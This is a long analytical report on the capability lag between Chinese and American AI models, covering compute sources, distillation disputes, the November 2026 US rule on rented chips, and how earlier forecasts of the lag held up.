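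The US government claims that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems as well as renting time on foreign clouds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The Next Web describes a separate arrangement with Alibaba for 20,000 Hopper chips, the same generation as the H100, but their location is unclear.

All these accounts point to Nvidia chips and none to Ascend, but they don't show how much of the work each set of chips did. The Alibaba chips alone could have been enough for pre-training. If each chip ran as fast as DeepSeek's did when training V3, 20,000 of them would perform 2 × 10^25 operations in about five weeks.

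It is harder to establish which chips Z.ai used to train GLM-5. The company writes that it adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Ascend. The work it describes ranges from kernels to the software that serves the model, but doesn't show that Z.ai trained GLM-5 on these chips. Z.ai also reports that reinforcement learning deteriorated within a few steps when it used a CUDA kernel to select tokens for sparse attention. This suggests that at least some of the post-training ran on Nvidia hardware, but doesn't show which chips Z.ai used for pre-training.

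It is therefore still unclear whether Z.ai pre-trained GLM-5 on Ascend chips or on Nvidia chips, owned or rented. The answer matters more for Z.ai's exposure to American controls than for why it lags, because training the model takes the same number of operations on either kind of chip.

### Efficiency gains at an ordinary pace

Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot claims that K3's design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026).

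K2 came out a year before K3, so even if the claim is right, Moonshot's efficiency rose slightly less than the threefold a year in the lag formula. Gains at that rate keep a developer from falling further behind, but they cannot explain why it is closer to the frontier than the formula predicts.

K3's improvement also owes more to compute than to efficiency. The model has 3.2 times as many active parameters as K2, so with the same amount of training text and a 2.5-fold efficiency gain, it would have 3.2 × 2.5 = 8 times the effective compute. It scores 157.4 on the ECI, compared with 146.0 for K2 Thinking. If 14 points correspond to a 15-fold increase in effective compute, this 11.4-point gain corresponds to a ninefold increase. The two estimates are close enough that compute and efficiency can explain K3's gain over K2. If K3 was trained on more text than K2, the expected gain would be larger.

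Surprisingly, K2 Thinking scores just four points below GPT-5, although K2's pre-training took about 1/22 of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. By the same conversion, four points correspond to about a twofold difference in compute, which implies that Moonshot used its compute roughly ten times as efficiently as OpenAI. It is hard to believe that Moonshot's methods alone were ten times better. Part of the difference may come from an error in the GPT-5 estimate, and part from reinforcement learning that the calculation leaves out.

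Interconnects thinks Z.ai is probably far more compute-efficient than OpenAI or Anthropic, and attributes this to a skilled team that has close ties to Tsinghua University. This view is informed but not based on a measurement. GLM-5.3 does show that Z.ai could get a large gain from post-training alone, though the amount of extra compute used is unknown.

### Shared methods and known targets

Chinese developers save a lot of work by reusing one another's methods. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 943.7 billion tokens to adapt it to sparse attention. Z.ai used the same method in GLM-5 and found that 20 billion tokens, about 2% as many, were enough to match the version of GLM-5 with ordinary attention. Moonshot's K3 uses the compressed attention that DeepSeek introduced with V2, and its way of balancing experts builds on V3's.

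This sharing partly makes up for having few chips. Once one company has tested a technique at scale, the others can skip most of the experiments. American developers keep more of their methods secret, so they probably repeat some of each other's work.

But American companies can read the Chinese reports too. Even with instant access to every method, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would still be ten months behind according to the formula.

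To get below ten, followers need help that the leader doesn't have. One form of help is knowing what to aim for, since each American release shows which abilities are within reach. scaling01 lists this among the possible reasons for rapid Chinese progress. Interconnects reports that American data companies also sell to Chinese labs, which may be buying many of the same reinforcement learning environments that American labs use. A Chinese developer could then buy environments that others had already found useful and release its model sooner. Interconnects stresses that the scale and effect of this trade are very uncertain.

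### The dispute over distillation

Distillation gives a follower more direct help. When a company distills its own models, as Z.ai did in the last stage of GLM-5's training, it can compare the probabilities that the teacher and student models assign to each token. An outsider who pays for access usually sees only the text. scaling01 therefore says that strict distillation requires access to the model itself, but still counts it as a form of distillation when a stronger model grades a weaker model's answers.

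Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba of distilling its models on an industrial scale, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of using 25,000 fake accounts in the largest distillation campaign ever directed at Claude. Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to train K3, but gave no evidence.

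The number of accounts indicates how much effort went into the campaign, not how much the resulting models improved. The claim about K3 also has a timing problem. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, so its answers can hardly have played much part in pre-training, though they could still have helped in the last weeks of post-training.

A Chinese blogger quoted by Morningstar replied that distillation cannot achieve K3's level of quality. According to genaiassembling's summary, Moonshot's technical report describes all nine teacher models as the company's own. That applies to the final distillation, but Moonshot could still have used American models' answers earlier, for example to train those teachers.

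Z.ai documents its own limited use of American models. For reinforcement learning in maths and science, it wanted problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger "teacher models", such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. A stronger model can show in advance that a problem is solvable, so the lab avoids wasting compute on faulty or hopeless ones. This does not require training on the stronger model's answers, and it would be hard to detect because the requests look like ordinary maths questions.

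In an experiment in DeepSeek's report on R1, distillation improved a model's reasoning much more than reinforcement learning did. DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, separately by each method. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. After training on examples generated with R1, it solved 72.6%, close to R1's own score of 79.8%.

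That result probably overstates what a Chinese company can get from an American model, because the student model was small, the subject was mathematics, and DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning. American developers try to hide their models' reasoning, although Interconnects mentions a paper that found simple ways to extract it. In August, Interconnects called it puzzling that American companies had not yet blocked these methods and were asking the government for help instead.

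Interconnects nevertheless doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have stayed close, because a developer cannot distill training environments, the infrastructure to run them, or the algorithms for combining them. This argument is strong for GLM-5.3, whose gains came from more reinforcement learning, but weaker for earlier stages of training, where a stronger model's answers can replace expensive examples written by people.

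No one has measured how many months distillation takes off the lag. scaling01 looked for a date when Chinese progress sped up unnaturally, and found that scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster for Chinese developers than for American ones since some point between August and October 2025. But scaling01 does not consider that period a good estimate of when large-scale distillation began. The same pattern could come from the relative ease of catching up, a focus on the abilities that the index tests, or the choice of the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

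Tighter defences against distillation could provide a better test. By late November 2026, Ahmed was describing a "distillation crackdown" as one of the pressures on Chinese labs, whose models might fall up to nine months behind. But if the lag grows, it will be hard to separate the effect of less distillation from that of the new limits on rented chips, which arrived the same month.

### Why distillation cannot produce a lead

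A lab can only distill a model it can use. It has to wait for the model's release, collect its answers, train on them and release its own model. If these steps take three months, the lag is at least three months, even if the new model learns everything the original can do. When American companies keep their strongest models to themselves, the lag behind those models is longer.

A distilled model can surpass its teacher in some ways. It can combine the strengths of several teachers and do better on average than any one of them. It can also improve further through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the reward doesn't depend on the teacher's ability. Distillation can bring a Chinese developer close to the frontier with relatively little compute, but to go further the developer would need its own compute and good training methods, because once ahead it would have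 no stronger model to learn from.

### Flattering scores and early releases

Chinese developers have strong reasons to care about public benchmarks. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CAISI reports that its market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion by July. According to Interconnects, benchmark scores very directly affect Z.ai's share price, and the company probably cares slightly more about them than OpenAI or Anthropic do. Interconnects does not accuse Z.ai of deliberately tuning GLM-5.3 to the tests at the expense of its performance in practice.

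However, the model is probably narrower than its American rivals. It handles only text, and Z.ai can concentrate on the most valuable uses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve customers with many different needs. In *Reasoning is topologically simple*, GLM-5.3 solved 23 of 30 competition mathematics problems and GLM-5.2 solved 26, even though GLM-5.3 is newer and has a higher ECI score. The difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if Z.ai had concentrated on other skills.

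K3's performance is also uneven. arxiviq's *Kimi K3* reports that the model scored 23.4% on CritPt, a test of research-level scientific reasoning, compared with 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot acknowledges a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models.

The choice of tests can change the measured lag by several months, as it does for K3. It is a less convincing explanation for the six-month lag that CAISI estimated for GLM-5.2, because CAISI included a private software test on which the model did badly. Most of CAISI's other benchmarks were public, so its estimate may still be somewhat too low.

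Release dates also make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably needs only days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. A Chinese developer can use that time to keep improving its model. Interconnects calls this likely the largest single reason Chinese models stay near the frontier. scaling01 estimates that more thorough American safety testing could add another month to the true gap. Z.ai has started to delay some releases too. It gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and held back the weights until after safety tests.

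### How American companies divide their compute

In the lag formula, a compute ratio of about four gives a six-month lag. The ratio between individual models could be that low even if the American companies have far more than four times as many chips in total.

Model sizes give some support to this idea. scaling01 cites the head of Cursor, which makes coding software, as saying that Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models are similar in size to Cursor's own 1.5-trillion-parameter model. Outside estimates put GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 closer to 3 trillion. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it is about as large as the public American models it competes with. However, total size is only a rough guide to training compute.

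Chinese developers, like American companies, need chips for research experiments and for serving customers, though the American companies have many more customers. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of compute, according to genaiassembling. Epoch AI found that at Z.ai and MiniMax, too, final training runs account for only a minority of research compute, though its data for Z.ai cover spending from mid-2024 to mid-2025, before GLM-5. The division of compute can shorten the lag only if American companies put a smaller share into each model than Chinese companies do.

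This may well explain much of K3's short lag, since with a ratio of four the lag can be explained without distillation or favorable tests. It is a weaker explanation for K2 Thinking, which came within four points of GPT-5 despite an estimated ratio of 22. If that estimate is right, distillation and the choice of tests must have contributed more to K2 Thinking's result.

The advantage would also disappear if American companies concentrated their compute on larger models. scaling01 mentions rumours that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, and says that OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI are working on models of that size. On this view, K3 caught up with one generation of American models when the companies were already using the next one internally.

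A 10-trillion-parameter model is 3.6 times as large as K3. If its active parameters and training text both grew in proportion, training it would take about 13 times as much compute. With threefold algorithmic progress and no other help, a Chinese developer still training at K3's scale would be 11 months behind that model. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls 20-fold a year, the lag would be six to seven months.

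## The November 2026 limits on rented Nvidia chips

According to the White House official Michael Kratsios, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 at a data centre in Thailand. American rules kept Moonshot from buying Nvidia's best chips but not from renting them abroad. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence for large rentals of this kind. The rule restricts Chinese developers' access to chips but not their methods, so it comes close to an experiment on how much compute matters. However, American companies were cutting off distillation at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

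### Where Chinese developers get their chips

Chinese developers use chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that nearly a quarter of China's supply is rented and another fifth is smuggled, according to the Hindustan Times. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of the institute's study, puts the total for 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including 1 million rented ones. Before the new rule, the institute expected 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented ones. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips.

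The institute arrived at its figure of 276,000 smuggled chips by assuming that smugglers move 4% of the chips American companies planned to make in 2026, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from indictments and press investigations, which point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, its median estimate is higher, at 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

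The rented share of China's compute is uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% interval: 1.8 to 4.8 million), and ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third. In November, its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and lowered that share to about a fifth. Rented chips still make up a third of the compute that Chinese developers can use to train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic alone used roughly that much at the end of 2025.

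The share of usable training compute matters more here, because many of China's chips are poorly suited to large training runs. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese firms legally bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year to use for AI. These cards have no HBM and no fast links to one another, whereas rented chips are often in very large clusters. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which finds signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. Chinese labs can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

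ChinaTalk finds that about 94% of the overseas compute Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, close to Singapore. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

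### Money and chips

Chinese companies also have less money to spend. The investment firm Capital Group estimates that large American technology companies will make $791 billion of capital investments in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $118 billion (cited in Lee 2026, *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*). The American total is 6.7 times the Chinese one, down from about 7.5 times in 2025. Private investment in AI was 23 times as high in the United States as in China in 2025, but that comparison is less useful because it leaves out state money and most of what large companies spend from their own profits.

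The spending ratio of 6.7 is well below the 16-to-one ratio in computing power, so Chinese companies seem to get much less compute for their money. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms improve threefold a year and there is no other help, the lag formula gives about 12 months for a ratio of 16 and eight for a ratio of 6.7. Unrestricted access to chips would then shorten the lag by about four months but not remove it. The comparison is rough, because capital spending also pays for buildings and warehouses, and the stock of chips reflects several years of purchases.

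The Chinese government may add to this spending. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (2026) describes a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. That is $59 billion a year, half of what the Chinese companies are investing in 2026. But local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, which means much of the money would go to chipmakers that already can't meet demand.

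### What the earlier rules left open

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. In 2023, it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through their overseas affiliates, and many turned to renting instead. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that renting out compute did not fall under export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Some cases already required a licence, such as when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that earlier in November, Nvidia told data centre operators to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies, which would keep them under that limit.

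Washington has meanwhile relaxed its rules on some direct sales. Exporters can apply for licences to sell China the H20 and, since January, the much stronger H200. The United States takes a 25% charge on H200 sales. But Beijing wanted to protect its own chip industry and told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying the H200. In July, American officials called the number of chips shipped under the new policy "trivial", according to The Business Times.

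Beijing's block has not been total. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* mentions official exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, told TIME that China has reasons to look as if it might be blocking chips, because this pushes Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers and makes Washington think that China doesn't need American chips. Chinese demand for the H200 was strong outside China. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, about as much compute as China's whole rented pool. ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

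### What the new rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

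TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 750 H800s, but the run would have taken five months instead of 57 days. A run the size of V4-Pro's would take 750 H100s just over a year at 40% utilisation.

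Splitting a job across several sites doesn't avoid the threshold if the sites share workloads. The rule also applies to chips already in a data centre, because starting to rent them to a Chinese company now counts as a transfer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers compute used to train models on a Chinese company's behalf. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and a data centre's refusal to identify its customers is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve.

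Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS decides case by case and has not published criteria. A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports the sales each month.

The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, because BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, and Congress has not passed it.

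### The first effects

The rule quickly affected financing. A Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times reports that bankers were reconsidering loans for Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, planned to use for ByteDance. In early November, Oracle had already cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be delayed. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips.

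DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are more exposed because they make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise money. They also have access to far less investment than their American rivals do. According to Lee, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised more than ten times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as all Chinese AI start-ups combined.

Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report of 26 November that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, originally expected that month, was behind schedule. One source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The restrictions are very unlikely to have caused the original delay, because a model due in November should have finished most of its training before the rule existed, and data centres can keep serving Z.ai until February. Engineers at DeepSeek,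 Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that compute shortages had repeatedly slowed their work over the previous year.

Less distillation could also explain a delay at this stage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin's outlet that the American companies' countermeasures would affect Chinese labs sooner than the chip rule would, because the labs use other models' outputs in post-training. He expects the rule to have its main effect later, on the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

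### Ways round the rule

The easiest way round the limits may be to rent chips in the United States, because the rule doesn't yet cover American data centres. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Industry insiders told the Journal that Chinese companies were looking into renting in the United States and Europe through local firms without obvious ties to China. They considered this risky and thought it would be hard to find clusters large enough to train new models. The consultant Guo Shan suggests that middlemen could rent chips in Japan or Kazakhstan, but the rule applies there too, so they would have to hide the customer to make a large deal without a licence.

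An exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, could become another route around the limits. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance needs chips both to recommend videos and to train language models, and inspectors would have to tell the two uses apart. McGuire warned that a broad reading of the exception would make it an enormous loophole.

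Chinese companies could also get more chips into China itself. Many H200s are reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in. Smugglers have supplied enough hardware, including Blackwell chips, for several large clusters in China, though insiders say smuggled chips fall far short of demand. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track its chips' location.

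The rule's effect will depend largely on enforcement, which has worked before. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. ChinaTalk calls the new rule a strong tool but doubts that the Commerce Department will use it. A week after the rule came out, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over diverted chips. If the department grants most of the licences, the rule will cause little shortage.

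### The move to Chinese chips

The rule gives Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips. Chinese executives surveyed by Bloomberg Intelligence in June, before the rule existed, planned to raise the domestic share of their AI chip spending from 30% to 46% within a year. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that the new restrictions could speed up this shift. He expects the shift to become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software work well together. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Huawei's.

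More demand should improve the software for these chips, but it will not quickly increase their supply while memory is scarce. The rule also makes some Chinese-designed chips harder to obtain by tightening the conditions under which foreign factories can make advanced chips for Chinese designers. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung began to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. The rule is therefore more likely to reduce Chinese compute than to increase it over the next year or two. It could still help China in the 2030s if the extra demand pays for better factories.

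### What the lag formula predicts

If Chinese developers lose a share s of their compute, the compute ratio rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s), and the formula gives

added lag = −ln(1 − s) / ln(ca)

The table assumes that the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year (c). The third column assumes threefold algorithmic progress (a), and the last assumes that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 20-fold a year.

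| Share of compute lost | What it represents | Added lag, threefold progress | Added lag, 20-fold catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | All rented chips (Institute for Progress) | 1.3 months | 0.7 months |
| 33% | All rented chips, as a share of usable training compute (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 months | 1.1 months |
| 45% | All rented and smuggled chips | 2.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 65% | All American-designed chips expected in 2027 | 4.7 months | 2.7 months |

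Even losing all rented chips would therefore add little more than a month or two. The last row is an extreme case, because the rule does not take away American chips already in China.

The six months in the title of ChinaTalk's analysis is how much later Chinese firms would reach a given amount of compute, so the figure is much larger than the effect on capability. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10% of rented compute that the rule stops delays China by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay corresponds to stopping about half of it. If Chinese compute grows 1.9-fold a year, as the Institute for Progress expected, a six-month delay leaves China with 28% less compute than it would otherwise have. According to the formula, that adds 1.4 months to the lag in capability. ChinaTalk also expects the gap in capability to be smaller than the gap in compute.

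Press estimates of the total lag go up to nine months, the figure in Ahmed's headline. That is two and a half months longer than the recent lag of six and a half, and the formula gives about the same increase for losing all rented and smuggled chips. But less distillation could have the same effect. 80,000 Hours reports that compute alone should put China about 13 months behind, and that the Institute for Progress credits distillation with closing roughly half the gap. If so, distillation shortens the lag by about six and a half months, and blocking two fifths of it would lengthen the lag to nine months even if China lost no chips. The institute's estimate may well be too high, since it matches what you get by attributing everything compute doesn't explain to distillation.

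### Why one lab could lose much more

The formula treats the loss as even across the country's labs, but some rent far more than others. Losing 90% of its training compute would put a lab another ten months behind, or six months with 20-fold catch-up. A lab that lost all of it could not train a new base model, however good its methods. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Lin's outlet that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily than others on overseas data centres.

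A person familiar with Moonshot said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute. Longer intervals increase the average lag behind the frontier even if each new model is as close to it on release day as the last one was. A lab's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months and six months old if it releases one every 12 months, so the average lag grows by three months.

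The national lag would grow less than Moonshot's, because it depends on whichever Chinese lab is ahead. If Moonshot stopped training large models, a company with its own chips could take its place. Companies can also shift chips from serving customers to training, as DeepSeek has reportedly done, or serve customers on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. But the leading Chinese models of 2026 came largely from small labs such as Z.ai and Moonshot. ByteDance and Tencent have more chips, but they may not be able to match those labs' methods soon. If the most skilled teams lose the most computing power, the lag could therefore grow by more than the table suggests.

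### What to look for in 2027

Chinese models released early in 2027 will be poor evidence of the limits' effect, because developers will have done most of the training before the February deadline. Models released in the second half of the year will be better evidence. Even then, an increase of one to three months in the national lag could easily be chance, since the lag has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

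Differences between labs would be better evidence. If Moonshot falls well behind while companies with large stocks of their own chips keep pace, compute is probably the reason, since the distillation crackdown affects both. A shortage of training chips should also lead to fewer new base models and more updates of old ones, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, whereas less distillation should weaken the updates without delaying new base models. A lag of ten months or more that lasted through the second half of the year, with few new base models, would be strong evidence that compute is limiting Chinese labs.

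The opposite result would be that the lag is still six or seven months at the end of 2027 and labs that used to rent chips have released new, larger base models. This would be evidence against the importance of compute only if those labs had really lost their rented chips. Which licences BIS grants and who rents the Johor data centres will help show whether they had.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest a further check. They separate China's home-grown capabilities, based on its own compute, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and purchased training environments. If Chinese labs replaced rented chips with smuggled ones, or found new ways to copy American models, the lag could stay short without any advance in Chinese algorithms. The most convincing case for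 algorithms would be a model close to the frontier that a Chinese lab had trained on a documented number of domestic chips, with little help from American models.

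## What forecasters have predicted

People have been forecasting the lag since 2023, and some of their forecasts can already be checked, though the effect of the November limits on the lag won't be clear until late 2027. The reasoning behind a forecast matters as much as its accuracy, because two wrong assumptions can offset each other and leave the forecast nearly right.

### AI 2027 and the concentration of compute

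*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates AI research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays three to six months behind through 2028, although China tries to catch up by stealing methods and finished models. Many readers thought this underestimated China. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, replied in a companion essay, "Why America Wins", that "it all comes down to compute".

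The essay estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's chips suitable for AI and China about 15%, and predicts that those shares will change little through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and export controls made their compute roughly 60% more expensive. American companies were therefore adding about 6.4 times as much compute, not far from the fivefold difference in the existing stock.

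However, no developer trains a model on a whole country's chips. The essay estimates that Google, probably the best-supplied company, has about 15% of world compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. It then assumes that China begins to pool its chips in 2026 and soon puts 10% of world compute into a single national project, while American companies keep competing with one another and the leading one has only 15–20%. The lag formula shows how much the lag depends on this assumption. The table uses fivefold yearly growth in the leader's compute, threefold algorithmic progress and no delay in methods.

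| Comparison | Shares of world compute | Compute ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and the leading American company | 1% and 10–15% | 10–15 | 10–12 months |
| China and the United States | 15% and 75% | 5 | 7 months |
| Chinese national project and leading American project | 10% and 15–20% | 1.5–2 | 2–3 months |

Pooling would shorten the lag by seven to ten months without any additional chips. If American methods also took three to six months to reach China, the lag would be about three to six months, as in the scenario.

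The essay gives Chinese algorithms little weight. It argues that methods leak quickly between companies and countries, that the United States is probably ahead in them, and that researchers can't make progress without compute to test their ideas. To support the last point, it cites the project's own model, in which AI systems enlarge the pool of research talent a thousandfold but speed up progress only 25-fold. By that model, having two to four times as much talent would hardly help China.

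That conclusion seems too quick. If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of talent, and a thousandfold increase in talent raises it 25-fold, then doubling the talent speeds up progress by about 40%, and quadrupling it by about 90%. A country whose methods improved 40% faster than its rival's could make up a tenfold shortage of compute in five or six years, if it could keep the methods to itself. The essay's case therefore depends mostly on its claim that methods leak, so American companies would soon adopt whatever Chinese researchers found and run it on more chips.

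### Whether a national project has appeared

There was no public sign of such a project by late 2026. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, describes a Chinese lead that changed repeatedly during the year among DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and other companies. These companies are separate, with their own chips and investors. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer interprets the government's 2026 plan as an attempt to get more from existing hardware. The plan relies on national infrastructure planning, local oversight and wider use of cloud computing by businesses. These measures could make it easier to pool chips later, but they don't give one developer control of the chips.

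China also has less to pool than the essay assumed. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects each region's AI compute, puts China's current share at 11.5% by electrical power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less arithmetic per watt. H100-equivalents are the better unit for training compute. Both figures are based on who owns the chips, so they may miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If rented chips make up a quarter of China's supply, including them would raise the 5% figure to between 6% and 7%.

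If China has 5% of the world's compute, a national project that pooled two thirds of it, as in the essay, would have about 3% of the total. Against an American leader with 15–20%, the formula gives a lag of seven to eight months instead of two to three.

The forecast did better on the American side. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on computing power, predicted that the leading company would use about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. But individual training runs seem to have been smaller than predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain's public model of 2025 takes 10^27 FLOP to train. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Grok 4 took half as much and GPT-5 a fifteenth.

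The actual lag of six to seven months is at or just beyond the upper end of the predicted range, but the reasoning behind the prediction was less accurate. China had perhaps a third of the expected share of compute and did not pool it, but American companies put less compute than expected into each model, and Chinese developers needed relatively little compute to catch up with existing models. These errors largely cancelled out, so the accuracy of the predicted lag is weak evidence for the essay's view that compute decides everything.

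### Epoch AI's judgement of July 2025

Blablová and Rahman concluded in July 2025 that the extra cost of compute would seriously hold back China's efforts to scale up AI until 2030 or later. They said they could be proved wrong if export controls eroded or if China solved several technical problems in record time. Otherwise, they expected Chinese hardware to remain at least one generation behind.

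The forecasters cited low manufacturing yields in China, where fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies reportedly worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. They also pointed to how China divides its chips. Together, the Ascend chips that existed or were planned for 2025 could in theory perform about 10^28 operations a year, enough for 20 training runs the size of Grok 4's, but dozens of developers shared them, used many of them to serve customers, and got poor utilisation from large clusters.

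So far the judgement has held. Huawei probably made twice as many chips in 2025 as the 400,000 that Blablová and Rahman cited as its target, but Epoch AI later forecast that it would still be far behind Nvidia in 2030. Chinese developers have also continued to prefer Nvidia chips for training, as predicted. The memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had been rising by 24% a year, compared with 13% for other chips, and Blablová and Rahman thought that parity was possible in the next generation unless controls on memory prevented it. That has not happened, as Huawei's Ascend 950DT reaches 4 terabytes a second, half as much as Nvidia's B200, which is already two years old.

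This forecast is about scaling and cost, and it includes the explicit caveat that Chinese developers could still train frontier models. Chinese training runs as large as the American ones would therefore contradict it, but a short lag doesn't.

### Chinese researchers in January 2026

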